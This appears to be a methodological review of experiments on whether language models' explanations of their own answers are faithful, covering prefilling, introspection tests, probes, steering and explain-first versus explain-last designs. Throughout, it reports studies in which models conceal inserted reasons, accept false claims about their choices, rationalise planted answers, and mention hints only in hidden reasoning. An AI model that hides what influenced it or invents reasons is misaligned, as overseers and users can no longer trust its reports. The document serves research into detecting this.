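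An experimenter can measure how well a model can explain an answer from reading alone by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking for the first model's reasons. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used a similar control on an experiment in which models had to predict labels computed from their own internal activations. Success had seemed to require access to those activations. However, for one kind of label, simple classifiers given only the input text, as it enters the network, matched or exceeded the models' accuracy. Another kind of label largely matched whether a sentence described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues used labels that didn't, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

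### Reasoning that the experimenter wrote

Removing the reasoning is most informative when the experimenter knows what it contained and that it changed the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, arranged this by writing part of the reasoning themselves. They gave three open-weight models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each request had one item that the models almost always included, which was Einstein in this example. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave out that item, then let the model continue. The extreme version of the sentence said that Einstein was human and that the model hated humans, while the plausible version said that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

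The insertions reduced the share of lists that included the expected item from more than 99% for each model to between 7% and 44%. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?", or the same question about another item. They counted a reply as a disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The last column of the table shows the disclosure rate assuming that every disclosure came from a list that omitted the item.

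| Model and inserted reason | Lists that still named the item | Disclosure rate | Disclosure rate among lists without the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% | 16.5% |

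The paper's summary mentions a non-disclosure rate of over 90% and 30,000 follow-up questions, but the rate covers only the extreme reasons, which account for half of those questions. Across all 30,000, the average disclosure rate is about 24%.

The last column matters because the paper is inconsistent about which runs got the follow-up question. According to the method description, the researchers asked it only when the list omitted the item, but the results count a follow-up for every run with an insertion. If they asked every time, many replies answered a question with a false premise, because Einstein was in the list. For DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, correcting for this would raise the disclosure rate from about a third to almost two thirds.

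Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal what influenced them. That conclusion holds only if the model could still read the sentence inserted into its reasoning when it answered the follow-up, and many chat formats drop earlier reasoning. In one reply they quote, the model describes an emotional instruction in its private reasoning, so it could evidently read the sentence in that run. In any run where the format had dropped the reasoning, the model could at best have guessed the inserted reason, so a wrong explanation would not be concealment.

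Qwen3-235B disclosed 70.9% of the plausible reasons and 17.9% of the extreme ones. Missing reasoning can't easily explain this difference, because the researchers asked about both kinds in the same way. Perhaps the model avoids repeating hateful text, or doesn't treat the extreme sentence as its own because it is so unlike the model's usual reasoning. Some plausible reasons may also be easy to guess. A model asked why it left out Coca-Cola might mention sugar without having read about it. Repeating the follow-up with the reasoning deliberately removed would show how often the models guess right.

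In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, researchers put an extreme sentence about Abraham Lincoln in one of three places. When it was in the user's message, the model left Lincoln out of a list of presidents and gave the user's instruction as the reason. When it was in the developer's instructions or the model's own reasoning, the model still left him out but gave historical criteria instead. This suggests that the apparent source of a reason affects whether the model reports it, although the case study covers only one question. The developer's instructions may also have discouraged disclosure, because they described the reasoning section as private and hidden from the user unless the model gave permission.

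As further evidence of concealment, the paper reports that Qwen3-8B's activations during these explanations correlated with its activations during sycophancy (up to 0.56) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). Those are the highest values for any of the 50 items, so the correlations may be much weaker in a typical reply.

### Reasons for an answer the model didn't give

An experimenter can also leave the conversation in place and misreport the answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the swapped-photograph choice-blindness experiment for language models. Fifteen models each read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better response in each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger.

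In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 picked the second response and called the first "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was then told that it had preferred the first, it wrote that the first was stronger because it directly addressed the user's request. However, nine of the 15 models accepted false claims about their choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted them in 4.1 to 33.0%.

Wu then had the models write only the letter of their choice in the first turn. Without their reasoning in context, acceptance of the false attributions rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models rejected nearly all the false attributions with or without it. The claim in the paper's summary that removing the reasoning makes acceptance surge from near zero to over 50% describes only one model, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

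Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching the message against the text of their earlier reply. That seems right, but the comparison changes more than whether that reply contains reasons. Models may have made some different picks when they didn't have to write reasons. This matters because they accepted a swap more readily when their pick disagreed with the human one. A cleaner test would have the model choose and give its reasons once, then continue from two copies of that reply, one with the reasons deleted.

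A model may also accept the swap despite noticing it. The letter of its choice was still in its context, whereas the people with the photographs had nothing in front of them to contradict the experimenter. When Wu described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and the model should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

The experimenter can avoid this conflict by replacing the original answer in the model's turn with a different one, called a prefilled answer, leaving no trace of the original in the transcript. If the experimenter writes that the model picks the second slogan and then asks why, any reason the model gives is a false account of what happened, because the experimenter made the choice.

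A model without hidden reasoning gives the same explanations, equally often, for a prefilled answer as for an identical answer it generated itself, because the text up to the request is the same. If 30% of its explanations mention humour when it picked the second slogan itself, 30% will also mention humour when the experimenter wrote that pick. The model can in principle detect that an answer was improbable, because its activations just before the answer reflect what it was likely to write, but it can't detect whether the answer came from a random draw or from the experimenter.

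Prefilling reduces the number of runs needed to study explanations of rare answers. If a model picks the second slogan in 2% of runs, collecting 100 explanations of that pick would take about 5,000 runs without prefilling and 100 with it. The method doesn't work for models with hidden reasoning. Such a model writes reasoning that leads to the second slogan before picking it by itself, but when the answer is prefilled, that reasoning is either missing or leads to a different slogan.

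In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rate the same output more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn than in a user's message. Merely telling a model that it wrote the output had little effect. These results concern ratings, not reasons, so an experiment on reasons should still test the answer's position and its stated author separately, as the table of five contexts does. If only the position matters, a fresh context that says "You gave this answer" won't reproduce what the model would have said in the original conversation.

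### The model's explanation against an outsider's

If a model has access to its own reasons, it should explain its answers better than an outsider who knows only the question and the answer. Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with outside ones, using their test of how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to similar questions. The outside explanations came from other models that had given the same answer to the same question. The models' own explanations consistently helped more, even when the outside model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that self-explanations draw partly on privileged access, meaning information about the model that outsiders don't have.

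The comparison does not show what kind of information that is. Suppose one model predicts heart disease because of a patient's age, and an outside model makes the same prediction because of the patient's chest pain. The outside model may explain its own reasons accurately and still mislead an observer about how the first model will respond to a younger patient. The first model's explanation can be a better guide even if the model has no access to how it reached this answer. It is enough for the model to rely on the same general associations with heart disease when it answers and when it explains.

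A fresh context could help separate these possibilities. The experimenter could show the first model the question and its own answer, attribute the answer to another model, and ask for that model's reasons. If this explanation predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the original did, general views would be enough to account for the advantage. However, about half of the explanations came before the answer and may have influenced it.

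A closely related model is a stricter comparison than an unrelated one, as an experiment on a different kind of explanation shows. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what particular activation patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as the names of cities. On patterns held back from training, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B, from another developer, scored 70.3. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1, neither significantly different from the copy's score.

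The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 at first, and 74.1 after Li and colleagues improved the translation of the smaller model's activations into its format. Much of its original disadvantage therefore came from the translation. These scores concern internal patterns rather than reasons for an answer, but they suggest that an advantage over an unrelated outsider may reflect similarity between models. Experimenters who want to claim that a model has special access to itself should include a close relative among the outsiders.

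### Reporting preferences without seeing any choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, went further and asked models about their choices in contexts that contained no choices at all. They created 100 imaginary decision-makers, each of whom chose between one type of thing. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 for each attribute. With $x_i$ as an option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled to a common range, the decision-maker chose the option with the higher score

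$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i.$$

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 example choices for each decision-maker. The examples never mentioned the weights, and the models couldn't use common sense to guess them because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then tested the models' choices and self-reports in separate contexts. In one, the models chose between new pairs of options, and the researchers used 50 choices per decision-maker to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In the other, the models read a pair of options and reported their weights without stating a choice. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the later reports didn't come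 from general knowledge. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers whose weights weren't in those examples.

So a model can report something about its preferences without reading its own choices. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

The main objection is that the model may have learned its preference weights as facts during training. Fifty examples in which Macbeth picks the condo with lower ceilings may teach a model to choose such condos and, separately, that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model could then report the preference correctly without drawing on whatever drives its choices. Singh and colleagues (2026) make this point and credit Plunkett and colleagues, who had already raised it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection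 need to rule out causal bypassing*, named the problem causal bypassing, which occurs when an intervention makes a model's report accurate by a route that doesn't depend on the state it describes.

One of the original experiments partly answers this. Training on correct reports also improved reports about 100 new decision-makers, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had received no example choices for these decision-makers, so fine-tuning had not stored their weights. But common sense could have helped, because a model's untrained preferences about cereals probably resemble most people's. The extra training may have taught the models to express what they already knew as numbers from −100 to 100.

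Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this kind of self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. He cites an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking by adding a single vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking, although one vector leaves little room to store a separate fact about its behavior. However, a vector associated with risk might directly raise the probability of both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking".

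In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for causal bypassing inside open-weight models. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to choose according to the random weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report them. Its choices improved before its reports did. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, while the correlation between its reports and its choices was only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. If each example choice had directly taught the model a reportable fact, the reports should have improved much sooner.

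The researchers then trained a pair of small add-on modules for each of 32 new decision-makers. Both modules in a pair learned from the same data, but one built on the model from step 1,000 and the other on the model from step 3,000. Both led to good choices, but only the step-3,000 module led to accurate reports. For each module, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the similarity between the two patterns on a scale where 1 means they match. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored the other task much more efficiently than it did in the others.

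This is evidence against one version of the objection, in which training leaves one record that drives the choices and an unrelated one that drives the reports. It doesn't rule out a single stored record that the model uses both to choose and to report. In that case the reports would depend on what drives the choices, but the model wouldn't be observing itself as it decides. The similarity scores also overlapped, so some models that reported accurately may still have produced reports that didn't depend on the cause of their choices.

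Even in a fresh context, a model may be able to infer its preferences from its choices. In the one training run where Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before reporting, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training, when its reports without reasoning were poor. The model may have made some imaginary choices in its reasoning and worked out its preference weights from them. To rule this out, experimenters have to switch off the reasoning or read it.

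*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models merely repeat stored explanations. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a certain cue. The predictions it learned from were correct for the model as it was before training. A second part of the training kept its answers close to the original ones, but some changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour implied different predictions, the model's prediction matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. A model that had only memorised its training examples should have matched the old behaviour. Without the second part of the training, however, the result reversed, so the effect depends on how the model was trained.

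Even an accurate report of Macbeth's weights describes a preference that holds across many choices. It doesn't explain why the model picked one particular condo, especially if the two options scored almost the same and a random draw decided between them. Plunkett and colleagues collected choices and reports in separate conversations, so their experiment doesn't show what the models would have reported right after making a choice. An experimenter could add a condition in which the model chooses and then reports its weights in the same conversation. If it chose a condo with high ceilings against Macbeth's usual preference, its report would show whether it relies on the learned weights or makes up new ones to fit the choice.

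## Asking before or after the answer

If experimenters ask for reasons after the model has answered, they can compare explanations of the same slogan. If the bakery user asks for reasons in the first message, the model may write that commuters need a slogan they can read at a glance, and then pick the second slogan because of what it just wrote. The experimenters would then compare reasons for two different slogans.

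Siegel and colleagues credit Camburu and colleagues (2018) with naming the two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. Suppose the first message contains the request in both cases, with $r_1$ asking for the explanation first and $r_2$ asking for it last. The probabilities of getting explanation $e$ together with answer $a$ are then

$$P(e \mid x, r_1)\,P(a \mid x, r_1, e) \quad\text{and}\quad P(a \mid x, r_2)\,P(e \mid x, r_2, a).$$

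The order makes no difference if each pair of answer and main reason is equally likely under both orders. The probabilities may differ, because the model reads a different request in each case. An experimenter can check this by counting how often each pair occurs under each order and calculating the total variation distance between the two sets of relative frequencies.

There is good evidence that writing reasons first can change the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared answers that five small models gave directly with answers they gave after step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). For Gemma 2 9B, reasoning first raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 65.4% to 89.6%, so at least 24% of its answers must have changed. But it lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy at spotting anachronisms from 77.6% to 67.2%.

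If a model explains its answer after giving it, it already has an answer in its context to justify. For example, a model choosing between slogans might have listed a weakness of the fourth before choosing it, but may list only its strengths afterward.

Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish between causal and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depends on its text, which is possible only if the model writes the explanation before the answer. It is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer, which is possible in either order. An explanation can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. For example, if the fourth slogan's position led the model to write about brevity, and that text then led it to pick the slogan, the explanation was a cause of the choice but left out the slogan's position.

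### Announced and unannounced requests

A user can ask for an explanation in the first message and still get it after the answer, for example by writing, "Pick a slogan, then tell me why." A comparison of timing therefore has three arms: a request in the first message with the explanation before the answer, a request in the first message with the explanation after the answer, and a request made after the answer.

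| Arm | When the model reads the request | When it writes the explanation | What the request can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | Before answering | Before answering | Answer and explanation |
| Announced, explanation last | Before answering | After answering | Answer and explanation |
| Unannounced | After answering | After answering | Explanation only |

In the announced arm, the model may choose a slogan that is easy to defend, even though it hasn't written any of the defence yet. Comparing this arm with the unannounced one shows the effect of the announcement, and comparing it with the explanation-first arm shows the effect of the explanation's position. An experimenter who runs only the arms in the top and bottom rows can't separate these two effects.

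In published experiments where the explanation comes after the answer, the prompt often signals before the model answers that an explanation should follow. One of the predict-then-explain prompts used by Siegel and colleagues tells the model to give the correct option and then explain its choice on the next line. Worked examples can also signal the request. Models without instruction training were given ten examples in which an explanation followed each answer, so that pattern was already in their context when they answered.

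Any extra instruction might change an answer, even one that doesn't ask for reasons. A useful fourth arm would add a prompt announcing an unrelated task, such as translating the chosen slogan into French. If this changes the model's choices as much as announcing an explanation does, the need to justify the choice probably isn't the cause.

### Comparing the two orders

Siegel and colleagues had their 75 models explain both before and after answering, on three sets of questions that tested common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. Explaining first usually didn't make the models more accurate, and it didn't improve their faithfulness scores. With so many models and 20,000 word insertions per dataset, the study would probably have detected a large, general benefit, but averaging could have hidden smaller benefits for some kinds of question.

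They suggest that explaining first made no difference because the models didn't need to reason in advance to answer these questions. They compare this with earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, in which reasoning first helped a lot with maths but much less with other subjects. The result may therefore not hold for tasks where the model has to write out the steps to find the answer. It also may not apply to unannounced requests, because the prompt asked for an explanation along with the answer in both orders.

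Order also affects how an experimenter should measure influence. When the models explained first, their answer probabilities were usually closer to 0 or 1, because the explanation had already favoured one answer. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B had to choose which of two sentences violates common sense, one saying that rocks may float in water and the other that they sink. It explained first and chose the floating sentence with a probability of 99.7%. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Rocks mutely sink when placed in water", the model wrote that "mutely" made no sense in this context, then chose that sentence with a probability of almost 100%.

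These figures are probabilities of an answer after one particular explanation. The model's overall probability of giving the answer is an average over all the explanations it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x, r_1) = \sum_e P(e \mid x, r_1)\,P(a \mid x, r_1, e).$$

Suppose half of a model's likely explanations support each of two answers, and the model always gives the answer its explanation supports. Its overall probability of giving either answer is 50%, but the probability measured after the explanation in any single run is 0% or 100%. At temperature 0, a word that only just switches the model from one explanation to the other would count as a 100-point influence. If the model answers first, a similar change might move the probability from 51% to 49%, a 2-point influence. The experimenter can avoid this problem by sampling many explanations for each version of the question, but that takes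 much more computation.

The anchoring study that compared "could" with "did" also found little difference between asking for an explanation before the answer and asking after it, although the request changed the estimates. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect that asking first will alone make explanations more faithful.

### How early the answer takes shape

Explaining first might make little difference if the model is already close to an answer before it writes any reasons. Cox and colleagues looked for signs of this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activations. They took the activations at the last position before the reasoning, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". On 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no".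 The probe is the difference between the averages,

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}},$$

and a new run scores higher the more closely its activations point in this direction. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

They summarised each probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models.

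| Task | Range of AUCs | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

Cox and colleagues point out that the probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. But reasoning helped almost as much with sports, where the probes did fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.91. A probe with that AUC gets about 17% of answers wrong if its scores for "yes" and "no" answers follow normal curves of equal width and the two answers are equally common. Reasoning may have decided many of the answers that the probe would get wrong.

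A predictable answer can still change. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the answers mostly didn't depend on the written reasons. But when they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, even though the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. The probes therefore detected a strong tendency towards an answer, which contrary text could still overturn.

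To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations $v$ at every position after the prompt:

$$v \rightarrow v + \alpha w.$$

This technique, called steering, often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. The comparison matters because the unrelated changes also flipped up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the model were reduced to guessing between "yes" and "no".

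Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. In one run, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer to a question about sports. In other runs, it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so they may have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" directly as well as through an earlier leaning. Steering also had little success on the only tested model trained to reason before answering.

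*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports similar results for three model families. Just after the models read each option, their activations encoded how likely it was to be correct. When the researchers changed this encoding to favour a particular option, the models made up reasoning to support it. This kind of justification was less common for questions that require step-by-step maths.

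Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. Three models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The researchers called a run "motivated" if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, and they left out runs whose reasoning mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes distinguished motivated runs from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

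A narrower test measured how well the probes could separate motivated runs from runs in which the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. They did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a language model that read the complete reasoning. So at least when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, reading it may reveal little more about the hint's influence than probing the activations before the model wrote it.

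Another probe predicted which option the hint had pointed to. In one set-up, it was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 95% accurate near the end. This is consistent with the model returning to the hint just before it answers. But such a probe also worked in runs where the model rejected the hint, so information about the hint can be present without determining the answer.

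These experiments suggest a reason the two orders gave similar faithfulness scores. On easy questions, a model that writes its explanation first may already be justifying the answer it is leaning towards. The order of the text doesn't show whether the model formed its reasons or its preference first.

### Models that reason before every answer

A model with hidden reasoning may choose its answer before it writes its explanation, even if the user reads the explanation first. If the bakery user asks such a model to explain first, it writes its hidden reasoning, then the visible explanation, then the visible answer. The hidden reasoning may already conclude that the fourth slogan is best.

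An experimenter can still choose whether to make the request before the model starts reasoning. A request made then can change the hidden reasoning, and through it the answer and the explanation. With some models, the experimenter can turn reasoning off and simply compare asking before the answer with asking after it. But the result may not apply when reasoning is on, which is how many people use these models.

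The hidden reasoning and the visible text, which could be treated as the explanations "before" and "after" the answer, often disclose different things. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 responses where 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The table shows how often each text contained a word associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

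| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Where responses mentioned the hint also depended on its type. When a professor supposedly endorsed the option, 58.8% of responses mentioned this in both places. When the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 62.7% mentioned it only in the reasoning.

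Much of the gap may come from the difference in length. The reasoning was typically more than 4,000 tokens long, while most of the visible answers that Young examined from the models with the largest gaps were a single letter. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention a hint in any of its 819 visible answers, but a single-letter answer doesn't give any reasons at all. Long reasoning is also more likely to contain a keyword by chance, since the keywords include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation".

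Some of the responses Young counted as influenced may not have depended on the hint. Young counted every response that gave the hinted wrong answer, about 30% of the total, without checking what the model would have said with no hint. If the models would have got 30% of the questions wrong anyway, and spread their mistakes evenly over three wrong options, about 10% of all responses would have matched the hint by chance, which is a third of those counted as influenced.

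The clearest evidence that a visible explanation can do more than shorten the reasoning comes from individual responses that give reasons. In one, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported the view that diabetes raises the risk of urinary infections, but the hint pointed to a different option, about mineral deposits on catheters. In its visible answer, the model chose the hinted option and justified it with an account of diluted urine that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

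Young hypothesizes that rewarding only correct final answers in training teaches models to leave the process out of the visible text. To find out how these models would explain their answers when asked, an experimenter would need to follow up with "Why did you choose B?", once with the reasoning still in context and once without it. Comparing the reasoning with a one-letter answer doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two texts also differ in length and purpose.

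### When changed answers look like greater openness

Suppose an experimenter adds a cue to 100 questions, runs each question once, and asks for reasons after the answer. The model follows the cue in 60 runs and mentions it in 12 of them. The experimenter then repeats the test but asks for the reasons first. Writing them out leads the model to give a different answer to 20 of the 48 questions where it had followed the cue without mentioning it, and the results for the other 80 questions stay the same.

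| | Explanation last | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and mentions it | 12 | 12 |
| Follows the cue silently | 48 | 28 |
| Gives another answer | 40 | 60 |
| Mention rate among runs that follow the cue | 20% | 30% |

The mention rate rises from 20% to 30% only because 20 runs without a mention dropped out of the calculation. The model didn't mention the cue in any run where it had previously failed to. With ten times as many runs, the margin of error on this 10-point difference would fall from about 17 points to under 6, and the experimenter would mistakenly report a reliable increase.

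The same problem can hide a real increase. Suppose that explaining first makes the model mention the cue in 24 of the 60 runs, twice as many as before, but in 12 of those 24 it then rejects the suggested answer. The model now follows the cue in 48 runs and mentions it in 12 of them. The measured rate rises only from 20% to 25%, although the number of runs that mention the cue has doubled.

Replay can remove this problem when we compare two wordings of an unannounced request, but not when we compare timings, because runs that differ in timing separate before the model answers. Both arms start from the same question, so any difference between the complete columns of the table is an effect of the timing. But timing can also change the answer, so replay alone doesn't show how much the explanations would still differ if the answer stayed the same.

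### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to compare all runs, including those that no longer follow the cue. In the example, explaining first reduces silent following from 48% of runs to 28%. Open following stays at 12%, which gives no sign that the model has started to admit more. This comparison may be enough for someone choosing which request to use, since 20 fewer hidden influences per 100 questions is an improvement whatever the mechanism.

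The drawback is that the comparison combines the effect on answers with the effect on explanations. The experimenter also has to be careful when counting mentions of the cue in runs where the model didn't give the suggested answer. "I'm ignoring the suggested answer" mentions the cue but doesn't report following it, so a single count of mentions over all 100 runs would mix reports of following the cue with reports of resisting it.

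Matching on the answer works well in one situation, when a model without hidden reasoning gets the same question in two arms and explains its answer afterward in both, but only one arm includes an announcement. If two transcripts have the same answer, word for word, then the only difference between them before the explanation is the announcement. If the explanations differ by more than chance, the announcement caused the difference.

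Pooling many questions reintroduces the problem, because the model may follow the cue on different questions in each arm. The experimenter should match answers within each question and give each question the same weight in both arms. This excludes questions where the two arms never produce the same answer, which may be the ones where the announcement matters most.

Matching doesn't work when the model explains first, because selecting runs by their answer also selects the explanations that led to that answer. The same is true of hidden reasoning. The experimenter can still calculate how large the error might be. In the table above, if explaining first never makes the model follow a cue it would otherwise have ignored, 40 of the 60 runs would follow the cue under either timing. When the explanation comes last, between 0 and 12 of the 12 mentions could belong to those 40 runs, which gives a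 mention rate of 0 to 30%. When it comes first, the rate is 30%. Explaining first could therefore have raised the rate among these runs by 0 to 30 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

The range is narrower if few answers change. If at least 95% of runs follow the cue in both arms, with a mention rate of about 20%, changed answers can distort the comparison by only five or six percentage points. But keeping only such questions limits the experiment to answers the model gives almost every time. The results may not apply to close decisions, where a request for reasons is more likely to change the answer.

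A third remedy is to prefill the answer. To test the effect of an announcement, the experimenter writes the same slogan into the model's turn with and without the announcement, then asks the same question in both conditions.

The experimenter can then calculate how much of a difference in explanations comes from changed picks. In the earlier bakery example, the announcement made mentions of brevity rarer only because it changed the picks. Prefilled runs would show this, because the mention rate for each slogan would be the same in both arms. If the rates differ, the experimenter can weight both arms' rates by the same set of picks, which leaves only the announcement's effect on the explanations.

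Prefilling, where the experimenter writes the model's answer for it, can't be used to compare explaining before the answer with explaining after it. If the experimenter puts the answer before the explanation, the model is no longer explaining first, and if they put it after, it comes too late to affect the explanation, which may support a different answer. Prefilling also doesn't suit models with hidden reasoning.

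A planted answer can also influence what the model decides next. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three kinds of hint. In one, the model's own turn already contained an answer, and the user asked the model to explain its reasoning and then give a final answer. This hint changed the final answer more often than the other two, an expert's opinion and a tag marking the correct choice. An experimenter who prefills the fourth slogan and asks for reasons should therefore measure the model's own preference in separate runs, because a second pick in the same conversation may repeat the planted one.

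## Deciding between conflicting explanations

Suppose the bakery experimenter saves one answer, in which the model picked the fourth slogan, and continues from it 200 times, 100 with each of two questions. After "Why did you pick that one?", 70 explanations give brevity as the main reason and 10 give position. After "Why did you pick that one over the other three?", 15 give brevity and 60 give position. The request clearly changed the explanation, but the experimenter still doesn't know which reason, if either, to believe.

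### Four readings of a disagreement

| Reading | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The requests asked different things | Reword both so that they ask for exactly the same thing | The difference disappears |
| One request made the model readier to name position | Check how often the model names features that had no influence | It names those more often too |
| One request gave the model better access to the cause | Measure what influenced the answer, and put both requests to a different model that reads the transcript | The model reports more true causes and no more false ones, and the other model doesn't improve as much |
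| No reason existed until the model was asked | Remove the reported reasons from the input, separately and together, and rerun the decision | The model picks the slogan as often as before |

Asking a model "Why that one?" about a slogan it picked from four invites it to describe the slogan's merits, while adding "over the other three" invites it to describe what sets the slogan apart. Both answers can be true. The same holds when one question asks what could have led to the pick and another asks what did. To check whether the explanations conflict, the experimenter can use both wordings to ask for the one feature whose removal would most probably have changed the pick. If the reasons now match, the original explanations did not really conflict.

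The comparison may instead have made the model more likely to name any feature that distinguishes the slogans, which would lower its criterion without raising $d'$. For example, the fourth slogan might be the only one with an exclamation mark, and reruns might have shown that removing it makes no difference. If the model also cites the exclamation mark more often after the second request, its mentions of position are weaker evidence.

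A claim that a model has better access to its own internal states needs more support. Singh and colleagues argue that an experiment demonstrates introspection only if the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input, and if rival accounts predict different reports. They applied this standard to Lindsey's experiment, in which models had to detect that someone had altered their activations. There, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as alterations of their activations, even when told to distinguish such alterations from the prompt's influence.

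In the bakery case, the phrase "over the other three" may instead remind any reader that models often favour certain places in a list. One way to test this is to show the transcript to a different model. If its explanations also shift from brevity to position, the wording probably helped the original model guess better, without any special access to its own workings.

The last possibility is that the model made up both reasons in response to the requests. If the model chooses the fourth slogan just as often after the experimenter lengthens it, moves it, or does both, neither reason explains the choice, though some other feature may have caused it.

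More than one of these interpretations can be true at once. A request may change the question slightly and also make the model more likely to name causes, so a positive test for one interpretation doesn't rule out the others.

### Why agreement isn't enough

A model can give the same wrong reason under every wording, because the reason sounds plausible each time. If the model had cited brevity in response to both requests, the experimenter might have stopped investigating too soon.

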